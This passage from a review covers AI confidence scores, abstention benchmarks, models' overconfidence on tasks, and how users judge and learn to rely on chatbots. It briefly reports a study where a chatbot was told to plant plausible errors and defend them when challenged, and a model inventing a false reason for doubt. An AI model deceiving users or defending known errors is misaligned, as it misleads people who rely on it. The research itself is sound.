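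The estimate comes from a simulation. The researchers invented confidence scores for 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and chose the scores to resemble those in an earlier study of real models. Right answers tended to have higher scores than wrong ones, but the two overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. On the curves they used, a threshold of *x* withholds a share *x*^1.8 of the right answers and lets through a share (1 − *x*)^1.3 of the wrong ones. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

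| Threshold | Errors avoided (of 250) | Correct answers lost (of 750) | Errors left, as a share of all questions | Errors left, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 63 | 41 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 121 | 144 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 174 | 299 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.71 | 200 | 405 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 237 | 620 | 1% | 9% |

The threshold of 0.71 reproduces the estimate. Under these formulas it loses 54% of the correct answers, compared with 52% in the researchers' run. But the 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. About 13% of the answers a user sees would be wrong. To reduce that to 5%, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers, although this number isn't a reliable prediction because it depends on the extreme end of an invented curve.

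Drawing on three earlier studies, Yona and colleagues also report that the AUROC for real models on factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, another found at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and the third found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. The range is a rough summary, because none of these figures is close to 0.85 and the named models are old. Yona and colleagues estimate that the same cut in errors would mean losing about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85. The loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above.

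A confidence threshold can be worthwhile even if it discards some correct answers. In the Marvin game, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16. With those payoffs, a user who accepted all 1,000 answers would lose $10, while a threshold of 0.6 would let her make about $6. But if a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, the same threshold would reduce her gain by a quarter compared with accepting every answer.

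### How models do on confidence tests

Models have usually overestimated their own accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). All five were about equally confident, even though their accuracy differed widely. People who answered similar questions were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

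Some newer models do better. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored each model's stated confidence with the Brier score:

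Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored slightly worse, 0.121, at high effort.

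ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy, which suggests even better discrimination. But this was one person, and few users ask a chatbot questions like these.

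A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 factual questions. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero; final scores range from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero in the early results, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13.

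The best score had risen to 54 by October, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned that score. Its published results imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scored 46 because it answered about 22% wrongly.

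The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct. It can be misleading without the accuracy figure. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined almost every question it couldn't answer and may have answered very few correctly.

Carbon's results suggest that the simulation overstates how many correct answers the best current models would lose. If Carbon would have been right on a third of the questions it didn't fully answer, its error rate would have been about 29% had it answered everything. By holding back, it cut this to 5% and lost about 17% of the correct answers it would have given. Even if it would have been right on all the questions it didn't fully answer, it lost at most 39%, compared with 52% in the simulation. Measuring the actual loss would require making the model answer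 every question.

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and only a little by getting better at recognising what they don't know. Carbon may be an exception. In Artificial Analysis's April results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that it answered 37% of questions wrongly. In October, Carbon was right about as often but wrong far less often. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

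### Can a model predict whether it will succeed?

A person about to delegate a long task wants to know whether the model can do the whole job, preferably before it starts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

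The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half, and its profits rose.

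Sonnet had become more cautious, but it was no better at predicting which tasks it could do. Its estimates, like every other model's, were still too high. The models accepted or declined tasks roughly sensibly given their estimates, so their poor results came mainly from the estimates.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

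*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question with newer models and 100 harder repairs. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, or after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
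|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The copies that had seen the finished code did slightly worse than those that hadn't, perhaps because plausible code made their estimates too optimistic. But with only 100 tasks, all these differences could be due to chance. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 before the work, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78.

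Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost, from 23 to 52 cents per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so it didn't help identify the failures. The researchers could correct that model's overconfidence more accurately by rescaling its original estimates, at no extra cost per task.

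Asking models from several companies didn't solve the problem either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Tan and colleagues' second model helped because its mistakes were different from the first model's, but these three models were all too optimistic.

Confidence during the work was no more useful for Claude Opus 4.5. It fell in 97% of cases, and the average fall was larger when the repair succeeded (46 percentage points) than when it failed (38 points). This is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model judge the work, so it isn't clear which of these explains the opposite results.

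An outside prediction may be more useful than the model's own. Zhou and colleagues' statistical programs use the demands of each question to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. They separated successes from failures much better than these models did, although they made predictions about test questions, not long repairs.

### Training models to express doubt

Yona and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't have to choose between a confident answer and none. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it declines all 100 questions, it avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 correct answers. If it gives the answers and says it is unsure, users still get the 60 correct ones and have a reason to check.

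The researchers want developers to train models so that the doubt in their wording matches the doubt in their internal signals. To measure the internal doubt, they have the model answer a question repeatedly. Its confidence in an answer is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. Developers can measure this internal confidence, and train the model's wording to match it, even when nobody knows the correct answer.

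On one measure of how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Training a model to express doubt is difficult because the examples go out of date as the model learns. If the training data contain "I don't know" for a fact the model has since learned, it learns to express doubt about a question it could answer correctly. It may also learn a shortcut, such as expressing doubt about anything obscure, without using its internal signals of uncertainty. Developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious about this training, since users may prefer decisive answers.

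A deeper objection is that a model can't flag an error it doesn't detect. If it gives the same false pension rule in every reply, its measured confidence is 100%, and wording that matches this confidence will make the false rule sound certain. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can correct. They also cite a study in which models trained to confess to misconduct learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training didn't carry over to factual errors.

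Tan and colleagues found that a probe detected many repeated errors that agreement missed. This gives some support to researchers who think the missing information is inside the model and that better probes will find it. But the probe did even better with a second model's internal activity, so the first model's own signals evidently weren't enough.

How much this objection matters depends on how many of its errors a tool repeats. A developer can measure this by taking the questions the tool got wrong in testing and asking each one ten more times. Training the tool to express doubt may help where the wrong answers vary, but where they stay the same, the warning has to come from outside the model, such as a check against the current tax rules or a notice about that kind of question.

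## Comparing users' beliefs with the tool's record and choosing what to tell them

A warning about a weakness helps only if users don't already expect that weakness. A notice about arithmetic errors is of little use to savers who always redo a chatbot's arithmetic. Those same savers might trust the chatbot to combine tax rules, and might act differently if they knew how often it fails at that. A designer needs to know what users believe, as well as where the tool goes wrong, before writing any notice.

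### Asking users what they expect

Suppose the designer of a pension chatbot wants to compare users' beliefs with its record. She can do so in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from real use, remove personal details, and sort the questions by type.
2. Have an expert mark the tool's answers, and calculate the success rate for each type.
3. Show the questions without the answers to people like the intended users, and ask how likely the tool is to get each one right, from 0% to 100%.
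4. Show another group the same questions with the tool's answers, and ask how likely each answer is to be right.
5. For each type and each group, subtract the tool's success rate from the average belief.

The last step gives the excess belief. If savers expect the tool to answer 80% of questions on combined tax rules correctly and it gets 40% right, their excess belief is 40 percentage points. What people believe before they see an answer helps predict which questions they will bring to the tool, and what they believe afterward indicates whether they would notice a mistake. The designer needs a separate group for each measurement because someone who has just written down 80% may stick to it whatever the answer looks like.

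She also needs enough questions of each type. With 50 marked questions and a success rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so if users seem to overestimate the tool's success rate by 5 points, the gap could easily be due to chance.

She should count how often each type comes up in the logs, because people are poor judges of their own use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after a Monday, which almost nobody had predicted either.

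The order of the questions can also affect savers' estimates. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task into the next, even when the tasks were different. If all savers see the easy questions first, their estimates for the hard ones may be too high. Showing the questions in random order spreads this effect across all question types.

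People may also give careless estimates unless they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a participant's average Brier score determined her chance of winning $4. Participants were judging pictures of cells, but the same reward would work for judging a chatbot. The best strategy under this reward is to state what you believe. For example, a saver who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and a worse score, 0.30, if she says 100%.

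A reward also gives people a reason to cheat. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's predictions of an AI's choices with what several models chose. The errors were about 15% smaller among participants who were detected copying text. If they were pasting the problems into a chatbot, they were reporting its output rather than their own expectations.

Satisfaction ratings can't replace this procedure. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

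### How well people judge an answer they have read

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues carried out a version of the fourth step in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study involved 301 Americans and three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

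For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers measured calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

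ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If people are 90% confident in 40 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in another 60 answers, of which half are right, their ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.18. The calibration gap is the difference between people's ECE and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The last column of the table comes from the second experiment, which tested different wording.

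| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence was a much better guide, so useful information about their errors wasn't reaching the reader. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest, so designers shouldn't assume that such users will catch the tool's mistakes.

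The calibration gap is harder to interpret. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini, partly because that model's confidence was lower than its accuracy. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those the researchers used. A participant who knew how well the model normally did would therefore have seemed to overestimate its accuracy by 22 percentage points. The discrimination gap doesn't depend on the overall success rate in this way, so it is the more reliable finding.

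### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5's answers, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the phrase and the answer, in about nine words.

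People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Adding detail to make a tool seem more transparent may therefore just make its errors more convincing.

The wording changed people's confidence in the expected direction. To test whether it could also help them spot errors, the researchers selected the estimates in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "I am not sure" only if the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, and those for "I am sure" only if it was above 0.75. In the selected estimates, the discrimination gap was smaller by about two-thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. The calibration gap also narrowed for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and for GPT-4o mini people's ECE fell below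 the model's.

Nobody in the experiment used a tool whose wording matched its confidence. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), describes the phrases as linked to the model's internal confidence, but participants saw each phrase whether or not it fitted. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, still better than with default explanations. An additional experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave results similar to those of the second experiment.

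The doubtful explanations had another problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain why it wasn't sure of a correct physics answer, it invented a reason: two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. A phrase that expresses doubt without explaining it would avoid this.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Few of them knew enough to improve on the model's answers. A saver who learns that an answer is doubtful also needs somewhere to check it, such as an official tax page or an adviser.

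Users may not interpret expressions of uncertainty as the designer intended. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean 65%. The designer can check for this mismatch by showing people answers that contain the tool's actual phrases.

### What usage logs add

A survey records what people say they believe, but they may act differently when they are busy. Logs of real use can show some of what they do.

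Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They gave 77 people three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. A chatbot based on GPT-4 helped them, but the researchers had told it to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. The researchers measured overreliance mainly by how many errors remained in the finished work. For the survival tasks, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot.

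A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers split these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a computer to group similar windows. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their checks for consistency, and 18 of those came from people with notably high or low overreliance.

When planning the trip, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task before consulting the chatbot. In the survival task, they read its answer and then ranked the items themselves, while overreliant users went back to the chatbot for each item.

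Nine overreliant users paused before typing a follow-up question, apparently because they doubted the answer, but accepted it anyway. One wrote that they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Asking the chatbot to justify itself did not protect users in this experiment, because it had been instructed not to back down.

These patterns suggest overreliance but can't establish it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may paste quickly because they are short of time or don't care about the task, and say they have too little data to build a reliable detector. They also gave every window the person's score for the whole task, so the study can't show that someone missed an error at the moment they pasted it.

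In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied users' replies in 98,007 real chatbot conversations from two public collections, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model sorted the replies to checkable answers into three types: checking ("Are you sure?"), challenging (a correction such as "The notice says Monday") and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

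Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such answers, users questioned more than 70% of them. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in that tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. A designer could use the same method to look for types of question on which her tool often fails and users rarely object.

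Checking an answer was often difficult. Almost a third of the answers seemed to cite research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Software detected these appeals to authority, and correcting for its false alarms would reduce their share to about a fifth.

Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user wrote something afterwards, so the 28.7% doesn't measure how often people doubt an answer. It leaves out anyone who read the final answer and left, whether to act on it or to look it up. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the language model had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

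People can also notice an error and say nothing. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants using an ordinary assistant pointed out a planted error in 38% of faulty responses. They later said they had noticed the error in 50% and had at least suspected a problem in 73%. Hindsight may have inflated the last two figures, but counting the complaints in a log probably underestimates how often users have doubts.

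A complaint doesn't prove that the tool was wrong, either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12, and nine of those 12 had at least one error. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model and eventually caught a false claim, but another user dismissed correct statements about COVID vaccines as propaganda, so the designer still needs an expert to check the answers.

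It is just as hard to tell what users believe when they ask no questions. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced something like a document or code. They may have trusted the work because it looked polished, but Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that they may have evaluated it outside the conversation.

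Designers can still use logs to decide what to ask in the survey. For example, a designer who sees savers ask her tool to look up their pension balance could ask a sample of users whether they think it can access their accounts. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports signs of a possible misconception in 450 of 754 programming conversations. A language model had already picked out likely cases, so the rate isn't typical, and the researchers had to infer beliefs from what users typed.

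### Choosing what to tell users

A designer usually finds more weaknesses than users will read about. She can begin with the groups that have high coverage and a high error ratio, then rank them by a simple rule:

priority = frequency × (believed success − actual success) × cost of an error

The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. They cover 1,000 questions people asked a pension chatbot, with believed success measured before they saw the answers.

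| Type of question | Frequency | Believed success | Actual success | Cost of an error | Total cost of errors | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several tax rules | 100 | 80% | 40% | £500 | £30,000 | 20,000 |
| Pensions held abroad | 50 | 80% | 50% | £1,000 | £25,000 | 15,000 |
| Calculating a retirement income | 250 | 45% | 40% | £300 | £45,000 | 3,750 |
| Explaining a pension term | 600 | 90% | 95% | £20 | £600 | −600 |

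The total cost assumes that users act on every answer. Mistakes in calculating retirement income are the most frequent and cost the most, at £45,000. But users expect the tool to fail at 55% of these calculations, which would cost £41,250, so their beliefs understate the cost by only £3,750. Users would learn little from a warning, and the developer would do better to improve the calculations, perhaps by having the chatbot use a calculator.

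Questions that combine tax rules produce 60 errors, while calculations produce 150. But users expect only 20 of the 60, and an error on one of these questions costs more than a calculation error. If the designer has room for only one warning, it should be about questions that combine tax rules.

The ranking depends heavily on the cost estimates. If an error about a pension held abroad costs £1,500 instead of £1,000, its priority rises to 22,500 and it moves to first place. The designer should try a range of plausible costs before settling on an order, and if two types keep changing places, she should warn about both.

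A false belief also matters only if it affects what people do. Suppose savers act on an answer only when they think it is at least 75% likely to be right. Lowering their estimate from 60% to 20% changes nothing, since they wouldn't have acted anyway, but lowering it from 80% to 70% stops them. Yet the rule would give the larger correction four times the priority if frequency and cost were equal. A designer who knows roughly how sure her users need to be can leave out the types they wouldn't rely on anyway.

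Averages can hide the people who most need a warning. If half of savers expect the tool to get 80% of combined-rule questions right and the other half expect 0%, the average belief is 40%, the same as the tool's success rate. The priority would be zero, although half of the savers overestimate the tool by 40 points. To avoid this, the designer can calculate how much each person overestimates the tool, count any underestimate as zero, and average the results, which gives 20 points here.

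The rule also ranks underreliance last, because the priority is negative whenever users underestimate the tool. In the table, savers slightly underestimate how well it explains pension terms, which probably does little harm. But if they expected it to get only half of those explanations right, many might avoid it for the 600 questions it handles best, and the most useful message might be that it explains pension terms reliably.

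## Teaching users where the tool fails before they rely on it

Before users rely on a tool, onboarding teaches them when to use it and when not to. Besides remembering a warning, they have to recognise when a question involves one of the tool's weaknesses, even if it looks different from the examples they were shown, and then act on what they know.

Suppose the designer of a pension chatbot wants to teach savers that it often fails on questions that combine several tax rules. She gives them a rule that includes an action, such as "If your question involves more than one tax rule, ask an adviser before you act on the answer." Then she shows them examples, including similar questions that the rule doesn't cover. The chatbot can usually explain how much of a pension a saver can take tax-free, but it often fails when the saver also asks how taking that money affects how much they can pay in.

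Next, savers practise deciding whether to rely on the chatbot. After each question, they find out whether its answer was right and whether the rule applied. The practice should include plenty of questions the chatbot handles well, or savers may learn to distrust all its answers. Finally, the designer tests the savers on new questions without feedback. If she reused the practice questions, she couldn't tell whether savers had learned the rule or just remembered the answers.

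### Learning from selected examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) left users to work out for themselves when to rely on an AI. Online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to the AI. The researchers simulated the AI so that they knew exactly where it failed. The questions covered 11 topics, such as films or musicians, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

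A program chose nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. After each one, the worker saw the right answer and the AI's answer. She also saw two more questions, one where the same advice held and one where it didn't, and a list of words typical of the topic. She then wrote her own rule, which stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions.

Of the 50 workers who learned this way, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 looked at the wrong feature, such as the type of question, or wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. For example, "AI is good at people" was too broad when the AI was only good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a different way of choosing and presenting examples, only 14 of 50 workers found the right rules.

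The teaching didn't improve results overall. Taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100 and untaught workers 57.6, on a scale that gives partial credit. The comparison put taught workers at a disadvantage, because only untaught workers could see the AI's answer before accepting it. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those with inaccurate ones. The rules may not explain that difference, since people who read carefully enough to find the pattern probably also read the passages more carefully.

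Many workers with accurate rules didn't follow them. They scored 53.4 on the questions they handed over, but following their rules would have brought that close to 100, because the AI was perfect on its good topics. Handing over questions at random would have scored about 47, since the AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions. A few test questions came from the two topics that the examples hadn't covered, but these can explain only a small part of the shortfall. The researchers suggest that workers sometimes pressed the AI button because it took less effort than selecting an answer.

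In a separate simulation, Mozannar and colleagues used artificial learners who drew the right lesson from every example and always applied it. Four examples raised their accuracy at sorting images from 91.0% to 96.3%. The task was different, but the contrast with the human workers suggests that choosing good examples is easier than getting people to draw the right lessons from them and apply them.

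### Giving users the description

Half the workers had failed to find the pattern, so an obvious next step was to tell people what it was. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave users descriptions of how an AI behaved and set out three principles for writing them. A description should be actionable, so that the user knows whether to rely on the AI and how to override it if it is wrong. It should also be simple enough to remember, and significant, covering either common behaviour or behaviour with serious consequences.

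"The chatbot struggles with complex questions" is simple, but a saver can't act on it because she doesn't know which questions count as complex. Cabrera and colleagues drew the principles from earlier research and present them as a starting point. Their study used simulated AIs and invented descriptions, so it couldn't show whether descriptions of a real model's errors would be accurate enough to help.

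Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested real models and used the clustering method IntegrAI to write the descriptions automatically. Participants first read a card with basic facts about the AI, including its average accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case. Then, in each lesson, they answered an example with the AI's help, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of the group of cases it came from, with advice to use or ignore the AI on that group. They could also browse other cases from the group. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

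Users can't always act on a true fact about an AI's accuracy. In one task, participants had to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The card for this task gave the AI's accuracy as 86% for photographs with no traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four, but participants couldn't use those figures without already knowing the answer. They could use the 83% figure for roads with no cars.

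The second task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. About 50 people took part in each condition.

| Condition | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with advice beside each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
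| People with AI, no lessons, with advice beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct photograph in 20. The gain was statistically significant, but much of it may have come from practice. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without any descriptions, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this group's gain was not significant, but the two groups were only 2.2 points apart, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the descriptions helped.

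The lessons made no difference on MMLU. The researchers suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that the participants had little to add, and that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes showed uncertainty anyway. Everyone had also read the card, including the people who received no lessons. Stringham and colleagues offer another explanation, that IntegrAI's descriptions weren't accurate enough to teach. They also suspect that the experiment measured the wrong outcome.

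### Predicting when the tool will fail

To test this, Stringham and colleagues repeated the MMLU study with the same automatically written descriptions but a different measure. Participants saw 20 questions and, without having to answer them, said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not, or were uncertain. They then went through the lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again in a new order.

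Of the 20 participants, 18 became better at predicting when the AI would fail. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. But some participants were still right only a quarter of the time after the lessons, and results varied greatly by subject.

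| Type of question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Outside every taught pattern | 0% | 63% |

The falls seem to come from people applying rules too widely. One lesson correctly taught participants that the AI did well on questions related to sociology. They apparently put questions about moral scenarios in the same category, because these also concern how people behave. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards, which led them to rely on it where it was weak.

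Participants also made this mistake in the other direction. After learning that the AI was weak on mathematics and quantitative calculations, they seem to have applied the rule to statistics and machine learning too. The number of statistics questions they expected it to succeed on fell from 16 to 10. Their predictions about computer science didn't change, probably because no lesson mentioned anything similar.

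A designer could try to prevent such mistakes by teaching users where each rule stops applying. The sociology lesson might include a moral scenario, with a note that the AI often fails on questions about right and wrong. She would need to know which questions people confuse before choosing these examples, so it is worth testing the lessons on a few users and asking them to explain their decisions.

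The evidence that the lessons worked is weaker than the effect size suggests. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, whom the researchers recruited after a small pilot with online workers went badly. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time. The researchers didn't give participants the answers between rounds, but people may still have thought more carefully on the second attempt. Because both rounds used the same questions, the study can't show whether participants could apply the rules to new ones.

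Another problem is that five of the 20 questions, shown in the last row of the table, fell outside every taught pattern, so the right response to them was "uncertain". Participants could hardly know that no taught pattern applied before they had learned the patterns. If those questions counted towards the overall score, the rise from 0% to 63% on them would by itself add about 16 percentage points. The average gain was between 11 and 20 points, so most or all of it could come from these five questions.

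A more convincing study would use new questions in the second round and compare people who had the lessons with people who spent the same time on general practice. It would also report separately how often people correctly avoided the AI, correctly used it, and recognised that no rule applied.

### Why better predictions may not improve results

Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct when a person works with the AI. Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI's failures. People can get much better at predicting failures without any gain in team accuracy, because someone who knows that an answer is probably wrong may still not know the right one.

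Suppose a user previously accepted every answer, and now follows a rule to ignore the AI on one group of questions. The effect on team accuracy is:

change in team accuracy = s × (u − a)

*s* is the group's share of all questions, *u* is the user's accuracy on the group without the AI, and *a* is the AI's accuracy on it. If the group makes up 20 of 100 questions and the AI gets eight right, then *a* is 40%. A user who also gets eight right by herself gains nothing from the rule, even if she recognises every question in the group. If she can instead get 18 right by looking up the answers, her overall score rises by ten percentage points.

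Team accuracy had little room to improve on MMLU because participants answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly without AI. A group of questions can meet Stringham and colleagues' threshold for teaching even if the AI answers nearly 67% of them correctly. A typical participant who ignored the AI on such a group would lose about 14 percentage points of accuracy there. If the AI were right only half the time, she would gain just three points by ignoring it.

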